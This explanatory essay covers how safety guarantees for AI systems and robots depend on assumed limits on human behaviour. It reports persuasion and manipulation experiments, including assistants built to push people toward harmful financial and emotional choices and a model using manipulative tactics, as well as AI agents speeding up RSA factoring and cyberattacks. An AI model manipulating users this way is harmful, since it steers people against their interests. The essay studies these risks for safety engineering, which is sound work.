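Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with UK adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either a neutral or a manipulative assistant and measured how many moved toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions.

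An earlier experiment most closely resembles the planner in the online shop. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might bring a reward. They fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people in the ordinary game, then trained an adversary to steer that network toward one square. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It learned to assign rewards to the target square when the player was likely to pick it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to pick that one, so players rarely saw the other square's rewards. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network.

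The original data came from people who had not faced an adversary, but the data were enough to build one that worked. The bound that people would choose either left or right held throughout, but a bound on how often they choose each square would have failed.

All of these experiments exposed people to a system that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

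| Experiment | Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Moved toward a harmful financial option | +24 to +27 |
| Sabour and colleagues | Moved toward a harmful emotional choice | +29 to +30 |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Chose the target square | +20 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Signed a petition, in two studies | +13 and +20 |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Supported the side the chatbot argued | +21 |
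| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth | Supported the side the chatbot argued | +1 |

An average change of 20 percentage points means that at least one person in five acted differently than they otherwise would have. A proof that assumes people keep to their earlier choices would not hold for those people.

The stealth result is reassuring about one kind of system. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even people who received the message moved much less than those in the open conversation. But a bound also has to cover the most easily influenced person, and we can learn little about that person from averages. Velez and colleagues also deliberately restrained their chatbot, and they note that a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

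An engineer also can't measure an AI system's influence once and reuse the figure for other populations or topics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in three countries, on public policy, finance and health. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the effects varied by topic. The number of manipulative messages wasn't a very good guide to influence either. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal, but the two versions were about equally effective.

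Effects on opinions are also a poor guide to effects on actions. The two were essentially uncorrelated across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. Supplying information changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. An engineer who needs to bound people's actions therefore has to measure those actions directly.

AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans, so human performance can't serve as an upper bound on their influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI models were more persuasive than the human participants, even though the researchers gave the most persuasive people cash incentives and time to prepare.

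Road users adapt to machines even when the machines aren't designed to persuade them. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018, using a game-theoretic model, that pedestrians will step out more freely once they know that automated cars always yield. In a 2020 field experiment with ten drivers, Xiangmo Zhao and colleagues found that people who trusted automated driving followed more closely behind a car they believed to be automated, while skeptics left more room. Limits on human behavior that a developer derives from ordinary traffic may therefore be too loose or too tight once automated cars are common.

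### Quantilizers

Some systems offer guarantees that need no model of the person. One is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the messages that human advisers send in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top share $q$, and draws one of those at random, with probabilities proportional to the baseline.

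No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the baseline. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the expected harm from action $a$, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\gamma}[c(a)]$$

With $q = 0.01$, a disaster that follows one in a million baseline messages follows at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's messages. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to write down, and already accounts for whatever readers do in response. It assumes that readers respond to a message the same way regardless of how the system selected it.

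The baseline has to be very safe. If one in 1,000 messages from advisers is manipulative, as many as one in ten of the quantilizer's messages could be. The rate may well get that high, because manipulative messages often score well. The expected harm also grows with the number of messages. At one disaster per 10,000 messages, a system that sends a million could cause 100 disasters.

The bound weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each message separately. Suppose a manipulation takes three messages, and a human adviser sends each one with a probability of 1% after the ones before it. The whole sequence then occurs in one conversation in a million. If each of those messages is also the highest-scoring 1% at its step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ sends all three every time. In general, the factor for a conversation of $T$ messages is

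$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

or a million in this case, which makes the guarantee vacuous. To keep the factor at 100 over ten messages, $q$ would have to be about 0.63 at each step, so the system could reject only the worst 37% of messages each time.

The engineer can instead quantilize once, over complete strategies that specify a reply to anything the customer might say. The factor then stays at 100 for the whole conversation. But this requires a baseline of complete strategies, and evidence that entire conversations rarely end badly when the strategy is drawn from that baseline.

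### Bounds that change when people adapt

An engineer can also try to measure how strongly people respond to the system and choose a bound that allows for it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed the mathematics in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change what they predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of people's behavior when a system with parameters $\theta$ is in use. They call the distribution $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

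$$W\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

The distance $W$ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the designer keeps retraining the system on the latest behavior. If the loss curves upward in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $m$, and its slope changes with the data at a rate of at most $\beta$, retraining settles down whenever

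$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta}$$

The system then reaches a point where it fits the behavior it causes.

Suppose people in a warehouse move at up to 1 meter a second before any robot arrives. A robot designed for a higher limit $s$ yields earlier, so people learn to cut in front of it, and their top speed becomes $1 + 0.5s$. In this example $m/\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the condition holds. The engineer assumes 1 meter a second and measures 1.5 after installation, then assumes 1.5 and measures 1.75. The figures rise toward 2 without reaching it, so each assumed bound is false once the robot is running. An engineer who knows how people respond can assume 2 from the start, and that bound will hold. If the response were $1 + 1.2s$ instead, the measurements would be 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 meters a second, and would keep rising until people reached their physical limits.

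A safety proof needs people's behavior to stay within the bound when they are around a system designed for it. The sensitivity condition doesn't ensure this, because it concerns the whole distribution rather than its extremes. If 1% of people start moving 3 meters a second faster, the distance $W$ grows by at most 0.03, even though some of those people may now exceed the bound. The engineer also can't learn $\varepsilon$ without deploying different versions of the system among people. Even if the bound is stable, that may be because everyone has become reckless.

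Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when a world model is based on physics, the safety specification should also require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. A similar requirement for the sales assistant would forbid it from changing customers so much that the shop's old records no longer describe them. That is the right requirement, but checking that the assistant meets it takes a model of how the assistant influences people, which the engineer doesn't have.

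### Limiting what the system can send

The engineer has much more control over the machine than over the person, and a limit on its outputs stays true however persuasive it is. If the system can only pick one of $N$ prewritten replies, and $p_i$ is the chance that reply $i$ leads to harm, then

$$\max_i \, p_i \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \;=\; N \times (\text{average of the } p_i)$$

So with a menu of eight replies, even a hostile system can cause at most eight times the harm of picking replies at random. This is the quantilizer's bound with $q = 1/8$, and it compounds in the same way. The factor is 512 over three turns and more than a billion billion over 20, so a short menu is most useful in short conversations.

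Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), combine such a menu with a second method for systems that only answer questions. The designer hides a small, random share of the answers from everyone and scores the system only on those, by comparing them with what happened. The system gains nothing by influencing readers, because it is never rewarded for an answer that someone reads. It can still influence people by accident, and the method works only for questions whose answers the designer can later check automatically.

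Milder restrictions help less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, so limiting an AI system to one message would remove only about a third of the effect. A cooling-off period may not be enough either, since 36% to 42% of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later.

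The shop can also limit the effects of a conversation. If its payment software rejects any order above twice the customer's stated budget, and the assistant cannot change that figure, the original assumption holds for purchases at the shop, however good the sales script is. The software cannot stop the customer from borrowing money elsewhere on the assistant's advice.

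## Testing whether the bound holds

An engineer who assumes a limit on walking speed can't enforce it the way the shop's payment software can enforce a spending limit. A reviewer therefore has to find out how often people exceed the assumed speed, by how much, and whether they tend to do so just when the system is relying on the limit.

### How many clean encounters a claim needs

Suppose every encounter has the same chance $p$ of a breach, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no breach in $N$ encounters is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on $p$:

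$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Supporting a claim of at most one breach per million encounters takes about three million encounters with no breach. If people break the bound during the test, it must include more encounters.

| Breaches observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to support one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million |
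| 3 | 7.8/N | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/N | 17.0 million |

The test's main weakness is that encounters may not be independent. A robot that meets the same 100,000 commuters 30 times each records three million encounters. But if each commuter always behaves the same way, these amount to only 100,000 independent observations, and as many as 1 in 33,000 people could still break the bound.

Long runs need even more data, because the guarantee of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps shrinks as the run gets longer. With a failure chance of $\epsilon = 0.0001$ per step, the guarantee is about 37% after 10,000 steps. Raising it to 99% requires an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, which takes three million steps without a breach to support. For a run of any length, a 99% guarantee needs a breach-free record about 300 times as long as the run. To cover one robot working for a year, a company would need something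 like 300 robots working for a year without a breach.

### Small breaches and badly timed ones

Many breaches do no harm. The mobile robot in the earlier examples travels at 1.5 meters a second, brakes at 3 meters per second squared, and is designed for people who approach at no more than 1 meter a second. Each extra 0.1 meters a second of approach speed uses up 5 centimeters of its safety margin. If the engineer adds 20 centimeters to the required gap, people can exceed the assumed speed by up to 0.4 meters a second before the margin runs out. The reviewer should therefore record how much margin each breach used up.

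When people break the bound can matter more than how often they break it. Suppose they break it in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the robot is at its minimum gap in 2% of encounters. If the two events are independent, they occur together once in 500,000 encounters. If people break the bound only when the robot is that close, perhaps because they dash to get past it, the events occur together once in 10,000. To detect this, the reviewer has to count encounters at the minimum gap separately. Three million encounters without a violation include only 60,000 at the minimum gap, so the upper limit on the violation rate at that gap is 1 in 20,000.

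Hostile people choose the worst moment on purpose, so the reviewer can't learn much about them from a random sample of encounters. The reviewer needs testers who try to break the bound, and even if they fail, that is only weak evidence that the bound holds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but that users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

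### Estimating extremes from a smaller sample

Three million encounters may be more than anyone can record, but extreme-value theory is a way to estimate rare behavior from fairly unusual behavior. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, apply it to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which bars cars from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. They define "reasonably foreseeable" by a cutoff $\epsilon_F$ in events per hour, the kind of number that IEEE 2846 does not give developers.

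The analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and keeps only the values above it. For most distributions, the amount $z$ by which these values exceed $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, if $u$ is high enough:

$$G(z) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\gamma z}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the shape. A negative $\gamma$ means there is a maximum that nobody exceeds, $\gamma = 0$ gives an exponential tail, and a positive $\gamma$ gives a heavier one. If the situation occurs $m$ times an hour, the limit $x_U$ solves

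$$m \cdot P(x > u) \cdot \big(1 - G(x_U - u)\big) = \epsilon_F$$

Suppose drivers ahead of a car brake ten times an hour, and 5% of those times they brake harder than 3 meters per second squared. With $\beta = 0.8$, the table shows the braking that would be exceeded once in 10,000 hours on average. The last column gives the gap the car would then need in the earlier highway example, at 30 meters a second.

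| Shape $\gamma$ | Braking exceeded once in 10,000 hours | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.3 m/s² | 64 m |
| 0 | 9.8 m/s² | 90 m |
| 0.1 | 13.7 m/s² | 103 m |

The analyst would need about 200 hours of driving to collect 100 values above the threshold, compared with 30,000 clean hours to test a limit directly. But with 100 values, the standard error of $\gamma$ is about 0.1, so the analyst often couldn't distinguish these rows from the data. Physical limits help, since most cars can't brake at 13.7 meters per second squared.

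The method also assumes that the values above the threshold are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the rarest events have the same causes as the merely unusual ones. For example, data on ordinary hard braking contain no information about a car that hits a fallen boulder. Studying each quantity separately is another source of error. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) warns that road users react to each other, so their speeds and distances may not be independent. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, 2018) deals with part of this problem by modeling the risks of head-on and rear-end collisions jointly, using data from a driving simulator.

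Some evidence suggests that the approach works for crashes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes studies that used it to predict collision rates from ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than a direct test. This is encouraging for ordinary traffic, where the causes of crashes change slowly, but the data would not include a new kind of behavior.

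### What recordings of braking contain

A bound can rest on very little data, as do the braking limits that Certad and colleagues took from drone video. The calculation above also gives an upper limit on the share of future cases that could exceed each recorded maximum.

| Road user ahead | Cases | Hardest braking recorded | Share that could exceed it (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, van or bus | 328 | 2.01 m/s² | 0.9% |
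| Cyclist | 132 | 2.46 m/s² | 2.2% |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.94 m/s² | 16% |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 m/s² | 63% |

Certad and colleagues say the pedestrian figure may not be representative. Even the 0.9% is optimistic, because one road user can appear in several cases. That figure also applies only to traffic like that on the Aachen campus.

Drivers elsewhere brake much harder. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) calculates the deceleration that each driver exceeds in only 2.5% of braking while following another car. This level averaged 2.64 meters per second squared on local roads and 2.81 on highways, where the extremes also had a longer tail. A typical driver in that study would therefore routinely exceed the campus maximum. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) lists values that other researchers have used, including 3.0 for ordinary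 city driving and 6.5 for an emergency.

The choice greatly changes the required gap. A car with the same brakes and reactions as in the highway example, traveling at the campus speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour, needs a gap of 1.5 meters if the driver ahead never brakes harder than 2.01, and 20 meters if that driver may brake at 6.5.

Reaction times are harder to extract. Certad and colleagues left them out because the drone data lacked the necessary information. Video from above shows when someone starts to brake, but usually not when they noticed the danger. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* notes that some drivers may not brake at all when they need to. No limit on response time holds for those drivers, and a study that times only drivers who responded would miss them.

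### Whether a monitor warns in time

A *runtime monitor* compares people's behavior with the bound while the system runs. It can only check what the sensors measure, so it can detect that a pedestrian is moving at 2 meters a second, but not that the pedestrian hasn't noticed the robot. If it uses the same camera as the controller, it will also miss anyone the controller misses.

Detecting a breach may not leave enough time to respond. Suppose the mobile robot takes 0.2 seconds to react. With people approaching at up to 1 meter a second, it can travel at full speed until the gap is 1.375 meters. If someone starts running at it at 2 meters a second, it needs

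$$1.375 + (1.5 + 2) \times 0.2 \approx 2.08 \text{ meters}$$

at the moment the run begins. A run that starts at a gap between 1.375 and 2.08 meters ends in contact with a moving robot, even though the monitor works perfectly. An earlier alarm, at 0.8 meters a second, gains very little. Someone who accelerates at 2 meters per second squared goes from 0.8 to 1 meter a second in a tenth of a second.

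Monitors are more useful for tracking changes in behavior over weeks than over seconds. If the fastest pedestrian each day used to reach 0.7 meters a second and now reaches 0.9, the engineer can widen the bound before anyone breaks it. The reviewer should also test the monitor by staging breaches. If the monitor detects only half of the staged breaches, a record with no alarms in $N$ encounters supports an upper limit of $6/N$ on the breach rate instead of $3/N$.

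### Bounds that expire

Some bounds were true when an engineer wrote them and later became false. People may adapt to the system, as drivers do around automated cars, or get better tools.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on how hard it is to factor a large number into two primes. Cryptographers track progress in factoring with a set of public challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 3, 2026, when *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). Lu also used an AI coding agent, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

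Before September, an analyst could have counted 78 months without a new record and calculated an upper limit of about 4% on the chance of one in any month. That calculation assumes that every month is alike, but AI agents made September different. They didn't need a new theory of factoring. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing software to graphics processors. The computation took about 30 processor-years over ten days, or roughly 1,100 processors running at once.

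Ordinary computers still cannot break the larger, 2,048-bit keys in common use. But Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that agents had found cheaper ways to forge signatures with older 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys.

The public record works as a monitor for this kind of bound, but whether its warning comes in time depends on what the key protects. An organization can prevent later forgeries by replacing a signing key and no longer accepting the old one. Replacing an encryption key does not protect files that someone has already saved in encrypted form under the old key.

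Attackers can get faster without changing their methods. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, so a bound that lists methods of attack would still cover these attacks. But the agency also said that AI tools can find a forgotten key in minutes, so a bound that assumes attackers need months to find one would now be false.

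The warning also came late. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that only three weeks earlier, officials had said experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. The new tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC cautions that future ones may not be, so a monitor tuned to today's attacks could also stop working.

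A bound on people's capabilities should come with an expiry date and an event that would end it sooner. For a system that uses 2,048-bit keys, an engineer might write "valid until the end of 2028, or until someone publicly factors a 1,024-bit number, whichever comes first."

### Counting crashes instead

A company can also argue for safety from results, without stating any bound on human behavior. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

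| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human figure is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, separately counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles during an earlier period (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

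This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate. It also covers risks that a worst-case proof leaves out, such as faulty sensors, software errors and pedestrians who break the assumed limits. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures include harm for which another driver would be to blame under the RSS rules. For example, a car proven to keep a safe following distance can still be hit from behind.

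The data are much weaker on rare disasters. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is one per 35 million miles. Even if a kind of crash had never happened, the limit would be one per 90 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted 30 billion miles to test their target for fatal accidents, which is more than 100 times what Waymo has driven.

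Crash rates also apply only to conditions like those in which the company collected them. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Like the million-mile test drive, the crash record may stop applying if people start to act differently around the cars, whereas a proof still covers any behavior within its bound.

A fleet this large could also help test the bounds, because its cars meet pedestrians and other drivers far more often than they crash. If a company published how often people exceeded each limit its software assumes, by how much, and how close the car was at the time, a reviewer could check those limits without waiting for injuries.

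## What to do when no action can be proven safe

Testing may show that people do use the full range of behavior a wide bound allows. If the engineer keeps that bound, the robot may have no useful action that can be proven safe, in which case it stops. A stopped robot doesn't run into anyone, so collision counts won't reveal the problem, and the engineer has to measure excess caution directly.

| Sign of excess caution | What to measure |
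|---|---|
| An empty or tiny safe set | The share of recorded situations from which the robot could avoid failure |
| Constant intervention | The share of the time that the safety filter overrides the planner |
| Lost task time | Time per job, compared with a person steering the same robot by remote control |
| Risk passed to others | Swerves, blocked exits and near misses among the people around the robot |

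To find out why the robot stops, the engineer can replay recorded encounters and give the planner each person's actual path instead of the bound. If the robot moves freely, a tighter bound or a better forecast might help. If it still stops, better forecasts of people's paths cannot solve the problem.

### The freezing robot

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. One cause is that the regions where people might be, like the forward reachable sets described earlier, grow until they cover every route. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that robots can freeze even with perfect forecasts of each person's path.

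Suppose three people walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 meters wide, each taking up 80 centimeters. A robot coming the other way has a perfect forecast of where they will walk if nothing is in front of them, and that leaves it no gap. If it kept going, they would probably squeeze into 1.5 meters and leave it 90 centimeters. The forecast is correct for a corridor without the robot, but it leaves out how people make room for each other. Getting out of everyone's way can also be dangerous. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

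Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, instead forecast the robot and the people together. Write $f_R$ for the robot's path, $f_i$ for person $i$'s path, $f$ for all the people's paths and $z$ for the observations so far. The joint forecast is

$$p(f_R, f \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f)\; p(f_R \mid z) \prod_i p(f_i \mid z)$$

The factor $\psi$ is the product of $1-\alpha e^{-d/(2h^2)}$ over every pair of travelers at every moment, where $d$ is the distance between them, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Paths that come close together therefore get a low probability. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates. In the corridor, the most probable combination may well have people moving over.

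Researchers tested a planner that accounts for cooperation between people and robots by having a robot cross six meters of a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they attempted around 800 runs and completed 488. At close to one person per square meter, the best version of this planner performed comparably to a human operator. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square meter.

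This is good evidence that cooperation matters, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The robot depends on people making room, and someone looking at a phone may not. Diners barely noticed the first version of the robot in crowds, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator also had to stay within a few meters of it, which probably affected how people moved.

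Later researchers have agreed on why robots freeze but tried different solutions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot that expects no cooperation will choose a highly evasive maneuver even when it knows everyone's path. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers it around that zone. In difficult scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80%. The method works best when there is a way around, which the full corridor doesn't offer.

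### Why a faster person can always force contact

Sometimes the calculation leaves no safe action because the specification is impossible to meet. Suppose any contact counts as failure, the robot moves at up to $v$ in open space, and a person can move at up to $w$, which is faster. The person can turn at least as quickly as the robot and always heads straight for it. Even if the robot flees directly away, the distance $D$ between them changes at a rate of

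$$\dot{D} \;\le\; v - w \;<\; 0$$

so they touch within $D/(w-v)$ seconds. The person doesn't have to predict anything, only to see where the robot is. A person running at 2 meters a second catches a robot that moves at 1.5 from 50 meters away in at most 100 seconds. Because this works from every starting distance, the safe set is empty.

No improvement in planning or computing can change that result. The engineer could instead guarantee safety for just the next 20 seconds, which is possible whenever the robot starts more than 10 meters from the person. But the robot might have to spend those 20 seconds moving away, and it would still end up closer to the person, so the next guarantee would have to be shorter.

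### Changing which contacts count

The result changes under passive safety, the definition used in the earlier braking example, which counts contact as failure only while the robot is moving. The robot can then reach safety by stopping if it has enough room, even though the person is faster. Someone may still run into it, which may be acceptable for a padded cart but not for a robot holding a knife.

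Some jobs require contact with a moving robot. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, programmed a robot at MIT to pull a sleeveless jacket onto a person's arm. They count the person as safe if there is no collision or if any collision would be gentle enough. To measure how hard a collision could be, they use

$$\Omega = \frac{(e+1)\,\lVert v_R - v_H \rVert}{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

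where $v_R$ and $v_H$ are the velocities of the robot and the person, $m_R$ and $m_H$ are their masses, and $e$ runs from 0 for a collision with no bounce to 1 for a perfectly elastic one. The planner must either keep the robot out of the region where the arm might be or keep $\Omega$ below a limit.

The armhole forced the robot to stay close to the arm. The table compares the new definition with one that forbids all contact, for three limits on how far the robot could be from the arm.

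| Farthest allowed from the arm | Time with gentle contact allowed | Time with all contact forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 29.3 s | 223.5 s |
| 8.5 cm | 23.2 s | 87.0 s |
| 9 cm | 22.6 s | 25.8 s |

With an 8-centimeter limit, the planner that forbade contact had to collect much more data on the arm's movements before it could find a path close enough to the arm but outside its predicted region. Loosening the limit by one centimeter removed most of the difference, so a jacket with a bigger armhole might have helped almost as much as the new definition of safety. These figures come from one person and a single run per condition, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well it would work with other people.

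A limit on impact doesn't remove the need for a behavior bound, because a person can cause the impact. Li and colleagues used a limit of 1 for dressing. If the robot and the person's arm each acted like a 4-kilogram mass with no bounce, that limit would allow the two to approach each other at up to 0.5 meters a second. An arm that hit a stationary robot at 0.6 meters a second would exceed it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people stay safe whenever the robot has stopped.

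### Keeping a fallback ready

A robot can plan over a short horizon if every plan ends somewhere it can safely stay. Li and colleagues require each plan to finish with the robot at rest. The robot takes the first step and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one and stops. The robot must be able to stop within the horizon, which limits its speed. A robot that brakes at 3 meters per second squared and plans half a second ahead can go no faster than 1.5 meters per second.

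Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, also rely on people to help avoid an accident. They consider it too demanding to guard against a fully adversarial driver, and instead assume that drivers leave themselves a way to avoid a crash in case the robot car brakes gently. If a driver no longer has a sure way to avoid a crash, they assume that the driver brakes at least half as hard as the robot car, possibly while steering up to 18 degrees to either side.

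Before each action, the program computes everywhere both cars could go if the robot car took that action and then braked, while the driver used any of those emergency responses. If none of the possible paths collide and both cars end at rest, the robot car may take the action. Otherwise it brakes. It can therefore cross an intersection ahead of another car if slight braking by the other driver would be enough to prevent a crash.

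In 100 runs of each task with simulated people, the robot car was always safe and reached its goal much faster than a car with a hand-built planner. Then 18 real people drove the other car by keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to arrive before the robot car. The robot car was still much faster, but it now had accidents, somewhat more often than the car with the hand-built planner. Inala and colleagues had set the assumed human responses as aggressively as the simulated people allowed, and they suggest using data from real drivers to choose more conservative settings.

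The guarantee, called "safety modulo fault", covers only people who respond as assumed. As with RSS, people can still get hurt when someone responds differently.

### Slower robots and separate spaces

An engineer can often avoid these assumptions by slowing the robot down. If people may approach at 2 meters a second, the robot from the braking example needs a gap of 1.375 meters when it travels at 1.5 meters a second, but only about 0.22 meters at 0.3 meters a second. At the lower speed, it takes 200 seconds instead of 40 to travel down a 60-meter corridor. The robot could also slow down only near people, as long as it can detect them early enough.

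Fences, separate lanes and night shifts reduce the number of people the robot meets. They can enforce a narrow bound that would otherwise be only an assumption, but they take space away from people or limit when the robot can work. A fence must also leave a way out in a fire.

### Minimizing regret

Minimax cannot rank actions that all have the same worst outcome. The table lists the losses from three actions, on a scale where a serious injury is 10 and a short delay is 1 or 2.

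| Robot's action | Person walks past | Person stumbles into its path | Person charges at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Go slowly | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Go at full speed | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The worst cost is 10 in every row, because a person who charges at the robot gets hurt whatever it does. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing *regret* instead, which is the cost of an action minus the cost of the best action for the same human behavior:

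$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \max_{\theta} \; \Big[ L(u,\theta) - \min_{u'} L(u',\theta) \Big]$$

The charging person now adds no regret to any action. The largest regret is 2 for stopping, 1 for going slowly and 8 for going at full speed, so the robot goes slowly.

This is a sensible way to choose among actions that all carry some risk, but it gives no guarantee of safety. In the example, the robot saves a little time when people walk past but accepts a worse outcome for someone who stumbles. That choice depends on how the engineer weighs delays against injuries. It can also change when the engineer adds an option that the robot never picks, because the new option may be the best in some column and raise the regret of the others.

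### Accepting a stated chance of failure

The engineer can also allow a small probability of failure $\delta$ and require that

$$P(\text{the person is safe at every moment}) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form. It covers the whole run, so it doesn't weaken over time as a per-step limit does. But they have to assume that the person's movements are a fixed, smooth function of where the person and the robot are. This assumption is much narrower than a limit on speed, and it excludes someone who flinches at random.

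The margin the theory required was also too cautious for the robot to finish the job. The experiments therefore used a smaller fixed margin, so the actual probability of failure is unknown. An engineer who wants to quote a figure for $\delta$ has to run the robot with the margin the proof requires.

Someone also has to decide whether $\delta$ is acceptable. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of robots and the number of steps.

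### Harm compared with doing nothing

A delivery robot's specification might require that nobody nearby gets hurt. No policy can guarantee this against an adversarial person, who could punch a bystander even if the robot stayed in its box.

The engineer can instead limit how much harm the system adds. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes this kind of specification in the 2026 thesis for a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". For a behavior bound $B$, one way to write it is

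$$\max_{h \in B} \Big[ P(\text{harm} \mid \pi, h) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{nothing}, h) \Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The punch now cancels out, because it happens with or without the robot.

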